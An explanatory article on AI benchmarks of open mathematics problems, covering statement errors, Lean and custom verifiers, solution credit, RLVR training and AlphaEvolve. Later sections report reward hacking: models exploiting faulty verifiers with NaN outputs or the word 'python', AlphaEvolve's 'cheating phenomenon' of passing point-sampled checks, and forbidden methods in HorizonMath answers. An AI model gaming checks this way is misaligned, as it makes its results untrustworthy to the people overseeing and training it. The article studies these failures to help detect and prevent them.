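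The maintainers later audited 100 statements they had used to compare models and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as stated, which limits even a perfect solver to 96%. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had trivial shortcuts.

If 2% of a benchmark's statements are trivial, they can account for a large share of the accepted proofs when real solutions are rare. Suppose a set of 1,000 open problems contains 20 trivial ones, and a model solves all of these and 3% of the rest. It would then have about 49 accepted proofs, and 20 of them, or about 40%, would be worthless. If the model solved 44% of the rest, the share would be only about 4%. Someone therefore needs to inspect each success more closely on harder benchmarks.

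When a proof of an open problem is accepted, Yao and colleagues consider an error in the statement more likely than new mathematics, so they suspend the problem and review the statement before claiming a result. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in its Lean proofs matched the original problems.

Designers can catch many errors before giving a problem to a model. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests and basic facts about definitions. A test requiring a proof that x + 1 meets the odd-coefficient definition would have failed at once. The maintainers also run automated provers on the conjectures and their negations, because an unexpectedly easy proof usually exposes a mistake.

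It also helps if someone other than the solver writes the statement before a solution exists, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. The Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, was already in *Formal Conjectures* when a mathematician announced a solution in 2026. A Lean proof of the existing statement then confirmed the result. Readers can find out what was proved by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean has checked the argument.

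### Lean or a purpose-built verifier

Lean's main advantage is that a proof settles the question as formally stated. When a model instead submits a formula that matches 20 digits or an algorithm that works for every tested n, mathematicians still have to prove that it is correct in general. Adamczewski and Bloom add that with Lean, designers don't have to write new checking code for each problem, and that if a conjecture is false, a model can still solve the task by disproving it.

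The drawback is that the solver must find a proof and then express it in Lean, including any known theorems that Mathlib lacks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the distance 1 can occur among n points in the plane. The written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof cited a deep result that nobody had formalized, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. A model that found such a proof during FrontierMath Erdős would probably have run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and would have scored the same as a model that had made no progress.

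The audited set gives some indication of how difficult this work is. None of its 100 statements is an open problem. Half are research results that mathematicians have already proved, and most of the others are simple tests of definitions. Claude Opus 5, a strong model, proved 39% of the statements in a single response and 68% when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes. Some failures may reflect a missing mathematical idea, because the models did not necessarily receive the known proofs.

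A purpose-built verifier separates these abilities better when a single object answers the question. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that for every n, some run of fewer than 2(p − 1) terms from the start of the sequence 2ᵏ − k (1, 2, 5, 12, ...) produces every possible remainder on division by n, where p is the nth prime. For n = 3, p is 5, so the conjecture allows up to seven terms. The first four are enough, since they leave remainders 1, 2, 2 and 0.

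Claude Fable 5 disproved the conjecture with n = 550,172, which needs more than 17 million terms although the conjecture allows only about 16.3 million. An ordinary program could confirm this in seconds by listing the terms and the primes. In Lean, the model also had to prove an upper bound on the 550,172nd prime and show that one remainder never appears among the first 17 million terms. It did this for $56, but a model that found the same number and failed to complete the formal proof would have received no credit, even though a designer interested in discovery would want to know about the number.

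Some useful tasks do not fit Lean. The factoring challenge in FrontierMath: Open Problems measures how fast a program runs on a real computer, and this speed is not something to prove as a theorem. With a numerical check, one can also identify a promising formula before anyone knows how to prove it, whereas a Lean task requires a complete proof. HorizonMath gives credit for such formulas, although they remain conjectures.

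Lean's wider coverage is also uneven in practice. A problem is eligible only if it can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. In *Formal Conjectures*, 4,689 statements are labeled as number theory and 2,372 as combinatorics, but only 180 as algebraic geometry, partly because the library includes many Erdős and OEIS problems. The imbalance should shrink as Mathlib grows, but for now a high score on a Lean benchmark is mostly evidence about a few areas of mathematics.

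With either method, someone has to check that the task matches the original question. This is usually easier for a Lean statement, which may be only a few lines long, than for a purpose-built program. Many groups can also reuse a public statement and report any mistakes they find in it. Fifty of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős came from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI system wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but at launch Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to check them again.

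The choice should therefore depend on the question. If one finite object would settle it, a purpose-built verifier is usually the better test of discovery, and a Lean proof can follow once somebody has found the object. For a general theorem, only Lean, of the two, can confirm a complete solution. A designer can still learn from failed attempts by asking solvers to submit an ordinary written argument with the Lean file. Yao and colleagues allow such arguments and report them separately from the main score. Experts could read a sample of the arguments from failed attempts to estimate how often a model had solved the problem but failed to formalize the solution.

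## Running the test and judging what a solution shows

Once a problem has a reliable check, the designer still has to decide how many times a model may try it, how much each attempt may cost, and what the model may look up. Epoch AI makes these choices differently in its two tests of unsolved problems:

| | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | Four | One |
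| Limit on each attempt | One million tokens of output | $300 and 72 hours |
| Access to the literature | Live web search | Offline copies of papers up to 2022 |
| After someone solves a problem | It leaves the test | It stays in the test |
| Result | A list of solved problems | A percentage |

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.

### Attempts, budgets and web access

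A correct object is a discovery whether it came from the first attempt or the fourth. But extra attempts raise a score, as they do in integer-answer contests. A model that solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts has a 68% chance of solving it at least once in four. Four failures also don't show that a problem is beyond a model. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five on average will still fail four times in a row 41% of the time.

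Four attempts at each of 50 problems can use up to 200 million tokens per model. A token limit lets every model write the same amount, while a dollar limit lets a cheaper model write more. Results under a dollar limit are closer to what a user wants to know, but a price cut could then raise a model's score without any change in its ability. A token limit alone also doesn't count the processor time of programs the model runs, so a model that writes a short search program and runs it for a day could use few tokens but a lot of computing.

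Web search lets a model read the literature as a mathematician would. FrontierMath: Open Problems can allow web search because it removes problems once they are solved. FrontierMath Erdős keeps solved problems and blocks the web, so a model's only source of information about techniques published after 2022 is its training.

The instructions and software around a model also affect the result. In the January 2026 pilot, Epoch AI simply entered the problems into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve the warm-up variants. On the open versions, they sometimes tried numerical optimization when the problem probably required a new idea, and sometimes recognised that the problem was open and gave up. If a model gives up, it fails the test, but this doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem.

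### Why there is no percentage score

Removing solved problems from the test makes percentage scores misleading. Suppose a model solves five of 50 problems, and those five are then removed. A later, stronger model could solve the same five and three harder ones, but it is tested only on the remaining 45, so it scores 7% while the weaker model scored 10%. Epoch AI therefore reports which problems AI has solved and gives no percentage for individual models.

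The list has also changed for other reasons. It had 14 problems in January 2026 and 16 in late February, lost one in March, and grew to 50 in July. When a problem asks for a new record, someone can always try to beat that record in turn. Epoch AI plans to keep testing models on these new targets, but by default it will not count the targets as official entries.

Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable as posed, so even a perfect solver could solve only 30 to 45 of them. If AI systems had solved 15 problems, that would be 30% of the list but between a third and a half of the solvable ones. The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem, so the true number of solvable problems could lie outside this range. Daniel Litt, of the editorial board, concludes in his commentary for Epoch AI that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

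A single failure by a weak model is little evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable and, if it is, a model has a 10% chance of solving it. After the model fails, the chance that the problem is solvable is still 78%. If the model had a 90% chance of solving it, a failure would lower the chance that the problem is solvable to 29%. As models improve, their failures become evidence about whether the problem is solvable rather than about the models' ability.

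Failure on a whole group of problems is more informative. If ten problems each had an independent 60% chance of being solvable, the chance that all ten were impossible would be about one in 10,000, so a model that failed on all ten would almost certainly have missed a solvable one. Epoch AI therefore encourages conclusions about levels of significance, for example that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet made a major advance.

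If someone proves that the object a problem asks for does not exist, Epoch AI waits for mathematicians to accept the proof. It then marks the problem as solved by AI if an AI system did most of the work on the proof. Otherwise, it removes the problem.

### What a fixed protocol repairs

Most evidence about AI and research mathematics comes from announcements, not tests. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, objects that most of it was not collected under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom group his objections into four weaknesses:

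- Reporting bias: people announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
- Undisclosed cost: readers do not learn how many attempts a solution took or how much computing.
- Human guidance: mathematicians may have steered the model, and the prompts are often unpublished.
- Contamination: part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

OpenAI's announcement of ten results on 1 August 2026 illustrates the first two. The company put the cost of each result at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems had cost that much without yielding a solution. If there were none, the total was at most $20,000. If there were 190, it could have reached $400,000, or $40,000 per solution.

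A fixed protocol removes the first three weaknesses. The designer chooses the problems in advance and reports the result for each, every attempt has a published limit, and the model works without human help. Running all models under the same conditions also makes their results comparable, a fifth requirement that Adamczewski and Bloom add. Contamination is still possible even with unsolved problems, because an obscure paper may contain most of the solution.

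A protocol can also work without a verifier. Tao cites the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them under controlled conditions, and at least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten. But grading the 39 submissions took 30 expert referees, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that somebody has to repeat that work for every new system.

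These fixes apply only to attempts made under the protocol. In at least three of the four cases below, the first solution came from people working outside Epoch AI's own test. The problem's presence on the list shows that someone had judged it worthwhile beforehand, but not how many people had tried it with AI or what they had spent. In June 2026 Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which makes failures in its own test harder to count.

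### The hypergraph problem

The Ramsey-style problem is about hypergraphs, whose edges can contain any number of points. The aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one edge, so that for any choice of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the chosen edges.

For n = 2, three points with the edges {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet the condition. Either edge alone contains two points. Together, they contain points 2 and 3 once and point 1 twice, so the number of points contained exactly once is still two.

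Will Brian and Paul Larson conjectured in 2019 that the best known construction could be improved, but they could not prove it then or in several later attempts. Before any AI system solved the problem, Brian told Epoch AI that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it, and guessed that an expert would need one to three months. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it and planned to write it up for publication, with Barreto and Price having the option to be coauthors. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI and published the full conversation with the model.

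One reader commenting on Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* compared the case to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. On this view, Barreto and Price had led the model to the answer by finding the right prompts. Epoch AI's own tests are a good reply. Using the same software for every model and four attempts each, Epoch AI got solutions from three other models:

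| Model | Successes in four attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

The first three models are newer than the last three. Four attempts per model are too few to distinguish any two models, but together the newer ones succeeded in five of 12 attempts and the older ones in none of 12. If all six were equally good, the newer three would get all five successes only about 2% of the time, so models had probably only recently become able to solve the problem.

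Brian's reaction helps explain why. He had wondered whether the approach GPT-5.4 Pro used might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The solution removes an inefficiency from the construction he already had. The main difficulty was apparently carrying out a plausible idea. That would also explain how three more models could solve the problem within a few attempts when several mathematicians had failed to solve it.

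Passing the verifier did not prove the general result. Brian checked GPT-5.4 Pro's solution himself, and a later project, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, formalizes the result. Epoch AI did not check whether the other successful models could also write a general proof. In July it removed the problem because it considered the problem not notable enough.

### A solution that did not count

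Epoch AI had already removed a different problem on 5 March 2026. An AI system had generated a solution, and people had developed it further. Epoch AI decided that no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right, which was its standard.

Neither the AI system nor the people received credit for a solved problem. Epoch AI announced the hypergraph result as the first AI solution and counted one solved problem. After the second removal, the benchmark no longer included either of these problems. Someone who looks only at the current list will therefore underestimate how many of the original problems AI has solved, though not necessarily how many important ones.

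The March case showed that the selection process had misjudged the problem's importance. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because a result can be hard to obtain and still not merit a paper. Reviewers may also rate a problem lower after seeing an easy solution. A designer can reduce this bias by having mathematicians review the whole list again without telling them which problems AI has solved.

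### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s. Checking one means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows at 668 places each, or about 149 million comparisons. Order 668 had been the smallest unsettled case since 2005, when mathematicians constructed a matrix of order 428.

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X. Alpöge also announced matrices for every other order up to 2,000 for which none was known, credited two other people and Claude, and described the work as weekend fun. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* checking the order-668 matrix on a phone while waiting in a queue, using a short program written by an AI system.

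Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August, but called the decision provisional. It would revise the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

Nechita sees nothing wrong with publishing a matrix on social media, since anyone can check it, but accepts the criticism that the post did not explain how the team found the matrix. Nechita guesses that the team used some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing, and software that kept improving candidates until one worked.

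If the team found a new construction, mathematicians had been missing an idea, whereas if it mostly ran a much larger search, they had been missing computing power. Filling all the gaps up to 2,000 at once suggests that the method works for many orders, but doesn't show how much computing it needs. Checking the matrix proves that it is correct but cannot show why it was hard to find.

### The polynomial for M23

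The polynomial's roots must have the symmetry group (or Galois group) M23, which consists of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. M23 is one of 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. Mathematicians had found suitable polynomials for the other 25, nearly all in the 1980s.

Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, written before the task was solved, estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had made serious attempts and that an expert would need 3–12 months. It put the chance that the task was solvable at 95–99%. The first polynomial in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) has coefficients of at most 14 digits, but there are over 10²⁰⁰ polynomials with coefficients no larger than these, so random search was hopeless.

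Two mathematicians had come close in the 1980s. They obtained M23 by allowing coefficients built from √−23 or √−7 as well as fractions, but the task required whole-number coefficients.

The standard method is to choose three types of rearrangement in the group, then count the essentially different ways to pick one rearrangement of each type so that doing all three in turn restores the original order and the three together generate the whole group. If there is exactly one way, and the types meet a further condition, the required polynomial with rational coefficients must exist. For M23, no suitable combination of types gives exactly one way.

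Huang and colleagues took the combination with the fewest possibilities, seven, each corresponding to a curve that a computer can approximate. One curve stands apart from the others, much like a single rational root of a polynomial, and it produces the polynomials that mathematicians wanted. This is surprising because one might expect the seven curves to behave like the roots of a degree-7 polynomial with no rational factors, in which case none of them could lead to rational coefficients. Huang and colleagues call the result a miracle and say they have no conceptual explanation for it.

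The approximate calculations did not have to be rigorous. They suggested exact polynomials, and the team then used algebra software to prove that these polynomials had the right group.

The solution was less purely conceptual than Epoch AI had expected. Huang and colleagues used a lot of theory, but also a numerical algorithm from 2014 and an existing software package, which they applied to a case where the usual guarantee failed. The problem was difficult partly because nobody had a good reason to expect this calculation to succeed.

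The six mathematicians began the project at a workshop on AI and number theory in late May 2026 and finished the paper on 8 August. They used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies, and check results. They wrote the text and verified the final results without AI.

On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. To credit AI with a solution, it required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and it relied heavily on how authors described their own work. One author had said that the boundaries between the human and AI reasoning "are not clear", while another attributed some of the most important decisions to people. The ruling therefore meant only that AI had not clearly supplied the core ideas, and people might still have taken longer to solve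 the problem without AI.

### The "human + AI" label

On 16 September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had seen several cases in which people directed an AI system through many rounds of work and probably would not have succeeded without it. It relabelled several problems accordingly.

According to the September announcement, the old rule required complete autonomy for an AI label, but the August ruling on M23 had emphasized who supplied the core ideas. If Claude supplied every important idea for the Hadamard matrix while three people chose the goal, set up the software, and decided when to start again, the result would meet the August standard but not the one described in September.

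The new label makes such cases easier to record, but it can also change the totals. Epoch AI suggests counting "human + AI" problems as AI solutions in any analysis with only two categories. If the M23 polynomial received the new label, it would move from the human total to the AI total without any new information about how the team found it. A study that compares totals from before and after September should use the same counting rule for both.

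Authorship is also weak evidence for such a label, because the people who assign credit may have a stake in it. A company benefits when its model gets the credit, and a mathematician may prefer to keep it. Dated transcripts, code and notes would let an outsider see whether the model or a person first proposed the decisive step. Even a complete record may not settle this if the ideas developed over many exchanges.

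### Questions to ask about an announced solution

What a solution shows depends partly on how people obtained it. It helps to know how many problems they gave the model, how many attempts it made, what they told it after its first answer, and what the whole project cost, including the failures. It also helps to know whether anyone has repeated the result with the same model and no hints. It is best to repeat it before the solution becomes public, because after that a model may look it up.

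A solution may prove much less about the original question than a headline suggests, so a reader should also look for a specialist's statement of what it does prove.

Prior art is harder to assess. An existing result may already contain most of the solution without the mathematicians who attempted the problem knowing about it. Epoch AI said in January that it would treat such a solution as much weaker evidence of advancing ability, but that adapting known results in a new way would need no such caveat. It helps to ask a specialist what the closest earlier result was and how much work remained after it. The AI counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, for example, made a valuable connection using existing results. Thomas Bloom notes in his commentary for Epoch AI that it used deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, and added them to the tools of combinatorics.

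The time a problem has been open is a poor substitute for such an assessment, because decades without a solution may mean that few people wanted to do the work. One problem in Epoch AI's collection dates from 1982 and asks for an explicit description of a symmetry group connected with the 2-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory. David Roe, who proposed it for the collection, suggested that it was hard mainly because the answer would probably be messy. A solver has since found a description and, with Roe, proved it correct.

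Raw computing power can also make a solution look more insightful than it is, so the announcement should include the processor time as well as the cost of the model. Readers can then estimate whether the best earlier search program would have succeeded with the same resources. If so, the solution is still new mathematics, but it is mostly due to the hardware.

Bloom also asks whether the method solves other problems or changes how mathematicians understand the area, which may take years to become clear. For M23, mathematicians can start by trying to explain why one of the seven curves differs from the other six.

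## Using checkable challenges to direct research and training

A company can run a verifier millions of times, either to reward a model during training for answers that pass or to pick the best-scoring candidates in a search. Published challenges also influence which problems people choose to work on. These uses push research towards whatever the verifier accepts, so a faulty verifier can do more damage than one used only for testing.

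### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, using a program to decide which ones were good. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, most open reasoning models now rely on it. In a common version, training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
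3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem that asks for a formula. One attempt gives a correct formula, three return Python's "not a number" value, which a carelessly written verifier accepts, and the other 60 fail. Four attempts earn a reward, so the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242.

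| | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 1 | 1 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| Exploit | 3 | 1 | +3.87 | +11.62 |
| Other wrong answers | 60 | 0 | −0.26 | −15.49 |

The verifier gives the four accepted attempts the same score, so they all get the same advantage. But the exploit occurs three times as often as the real solution, so it gets three times as much reinforcement in total. The fault also reduces the real solution's advantage, which would have been 7.94 with a correct verifier. Training would then have made the exploit slightly less likely.

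Whether the exploit then becomes even more common relative to real solutions depends on the training method. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from training that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If such training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of every accepted answer to a problem rises by the same factor, so the model still produces three exploits for every real solution.

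In practice, training takes small steps, often with little or no penalty, and the more common of two accepted answers tends to gain probability faster. In a simple model of one problem, let p be the probability of the exploit, q the probability of the real solution, and V the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. The logarithm of p/q then grows at the rate (p − q)(1 − V), which is positive here because p starts at 3/64 and q at 1/64. Suppose the only possible answers are the solution, the exploit and one other wrong answer. By the time the verifier accepts 90% of attempts, 86% of all attempts are exploits and 4% are real solutions, and p/q has risen from 3 to about 23.

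Real training updates the same parameters on many problems at once. Li and colleagues studied this by training a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different acceptable wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem and penalised on the other 63.

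When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, but it varied too much between runs to show a clear increase. With training steps three times as large, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. If larger models behave similarly, designers should worry most about faults in code that many verifiers share, because the same trick then works on all of them.

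A verifier's random mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes a model can learn to trigger. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers because of the word "python", and the model's final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

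Training records alone can't reveal this kind of failure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a situation where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The same verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training and its records are identical. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of accepted answers in another way. If three-quarters of them are exploits, as in the 64-attempt example, a random sample of five would include none only about one time in 1,000. Moya and colleagues also show that feeding the results of these checks back into training can reduce exploits and increase correct answers.

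Finding a verifier's faults before training is better still. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends doing this by fuzzing, which means feeding the verifier many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Even in an ordinary test on HorizonMath, models submitted answers that used forbidden numerical methods, and training with a verifier that accepted such answers would have made them more common.

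RLVR has a different weakness on very hard problems. If all 64 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would get a reward in fewer than 1% of groups of 64. A company can train on easier problems and hope that the skills carry over, or it can use a score that rewards partial progress.

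### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A search system can use a verifier's score without changing the language model at all. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Both look for computer programs that produce good mathematical objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a scoring program and a few simple programs to start from.
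2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The system runs each new program and scores what it produces.
4. The highest-scoring programs form the basis for the next round.

Searching among programs favours objects with a short description, and many of the best mathematical objects have one. FunSearch revised a single Python function of up to 10–20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. AlphaEvolve can revise hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, partly because it benefits from stronger models.

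AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for an object instead of constructing it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute.

In one test problem, the solver chooses a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, aiming to spread the sum of two independent draws as evenly as possible. The scoring program computes the peak height of the sum's distribution, and a lower score is better. A uniform distribution scores 2. A formula once conjectured to be optimal scores π/2, or about 1.571, and later numerical work lowered the record to 1.50992. AlphaEvolve beat that record with a cheap language model for a few dollars.

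Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on it for several, and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

Some improvements were small but general. A Kakeya set is a set of points containing a line in every direction. In three-dimensional space with arithmetic modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound has the same first two terms, so the gain grows at most roughly in proportion to p. Google's Deep Think wrote a proof for one such construction, and Google's AlphaProof translated it into Lean.

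The results also depended on the user. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the prompt included the size that was possible, even without an explanation of how to achieve it. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to find. They doubt that it suits problems that need a deep new idea. They suggest using it to identify which problems in a large collection are hard for this kind of search and probably need a different approach.

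AlphaEvolve also exploited loose scoring, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". This happened partly because scoring programs tested a condition, such as whether a function is positive, only at separate points. For example, if a program tests a function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then cos(20πx) passes as positive because it equals 1 at every one of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes arose when the setup relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

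### Partial credit or pass/fail

A search needs a way to rank failed attempts. One of the 67 problems involves arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer until they meet. A score based on the distances between cylinders rewards each small movement that brings them closer, and Georgiev and colleagues found that this made the search faster and more successful.

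Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, faced the same difficulty with Rota's basis conjecture. A basis of n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors, none of which is a combination of the others. The conjecture is that any n bases can be written as the rows of a grid, each in a suitable order, so that every column is also a basis. For n = 2, suppose the rows are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), (1,1). The first column contains (1,0) twice, so it is not a basis. Swapping the vectors in the second row makes both columns bases.

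A pass/fail check would give the first arrangement zero, but Bérczi's score also gave credit for the number of valid columns. He found that searches tended to stall or exploit loopholes without such intermediate rewards. He ran about ten fairly short experiments on each problem instead of one long one, so that he could fix the scoring between runs.

Partial credit can also lead a search to a dead end. The best failed attempt at three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 produces nearly all the required pairs, but none of its squares can belong to a solution. In RLVR, rewarding the number of pairs could train a model to produce more such dead ends. It is safer to use partial credit only to guide the search, and to count a problem as solved only if the answer passes a separate test of every condition. If the partial score keeps rising but no answer passes, the designer should change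 the score.

### Prizes, public lists and competitions

The rules of a contest can influence how people work as well as what they work on. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize's publication requirement, for instance, encourages work on open models. In July 2026 the Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that looks for formulas for mathematical constants, invited people to use AI to prove a set of such formulas. It gave the highest priority to proofs in Lean or a similar system, followed by derivations that others could rerun in computer algebra software, and promised to evaluate ordinary written proofs only "when possible". These rules reduced the judges' work, but they also gave entrants a reason to prefer methods that produce output a computer can check.

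A public list of records can attract effort without any prize. *A curated collection of optimization constants* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) lists the best known upper and lower bounds for more than 80 numbers, including the one in the problem about sums of random numbers. By June 2026, the upper bound for that number was 1.502862, down from the 1.50992 that AlphaEvolve was meant to beat. Readers can easily see what would count as progress, and anyone can submit a better bound. The maintainers check submissions only for basic plausibility and mark the least verified bounds with an asterisk.

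The size of an improvement is a poor guide to its importance. In March 2026 two researchers raised the lower bound for the real Grothendieck constant, a number from functional analysis, by one trillionth. The increase is useless as a better estimate, but it proves that the previous bound was not the exact value. A much larger gain may come just from running a known method for longer.

A competition can also reward something other than new results. The SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, which began in 2026, uses questions about operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set. Given two laws, the solver must decide whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. For example, commutativity does not imply associativity. Averaging two numbers is commutative because the order doesn't affect the result. But it is not associative, because averaging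 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

The *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* draws on 4,694 laws, which give about 22 million ordered pairs, each posing a true-or-false question. Tao explains in the announcement that an earlier project had already settled all of these questions with formal verification. In the first stage, contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" to help small, cheap models answer them. According to daily.dev, the sheet could take up at most 10 kilobytes, and the organisers tested it on 1,200 questions. A plain list of all the answers would take about 2,750 kilobytes, so contestants had to look for general rules.

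Random guessing scores about 50% on true-or-false questions. The second stage therefore requires a Lean proof or disproof of each implication, which a program can still score. This pushes contestants towards methods that can justify their answers, though a short, readable explanation may no longer be the best way to win.

### Selling access to verifiers

Any organisation can buy access to Epoch AI's verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, but by September 2026 only OpenAI had done so. OpenAI also funded the original FrontierMath, but Epoch AI developed Open Problems independently and is its sole owner.

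A company that buys a verifier can score as many attempts as it likes, whether to train a model or to guide a search. The verifier doesn't reveal a solution, since nobody has one. Buying it is worth little for a Hadamard matrix, because any programmer can write the check in minutes, but worth more when the verifier contains difficult mathematics. A buyer can also discover what the verifier wrongly accepts, which is another reason for a mathematician to confirm each solution.

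The sales create a potential conflict of interest. Epoch AI chooses the problems, withdraws those it considers unsuitable, and decides whether AI deserves credit for a solution. Some of its income comes from a company whose reputation depends on those decisions. Epoch AI might feel pressure to choose problems that suit its customer or to decide unclear cases in the customer's favor.

Epoch AI's decisions so far don't show an obvious bias towards OpenAI. It withdrew the hypergraph problem as not notable enough after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI system to solve it, and it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix that a team using Anthropic's Claude had found. But two decisions are too few to rule out bias. Publishing the size of each sale would help readers judge the financial pressure on Epoch AI, and it could leave decisions about credit to people with no stake in the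 income.

### The verifier's rule

These methods all depend on cheap checking, which suggests that AI will improve fastest where checking is cheap. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". This claim, also known as the verifier's rule, includes a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

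- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The main argument is that fast, reliable checking lets a model make many attempts and learn something from each. Karpathy, another AI researcher, also considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that a model needs to be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward. The success of RLVR supports this argument. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

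Wei also points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the previous decade have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to check. Progress on hard-to-check tasks would be less visible even if it were just as fast. A fair test would compare tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easy they are to check.

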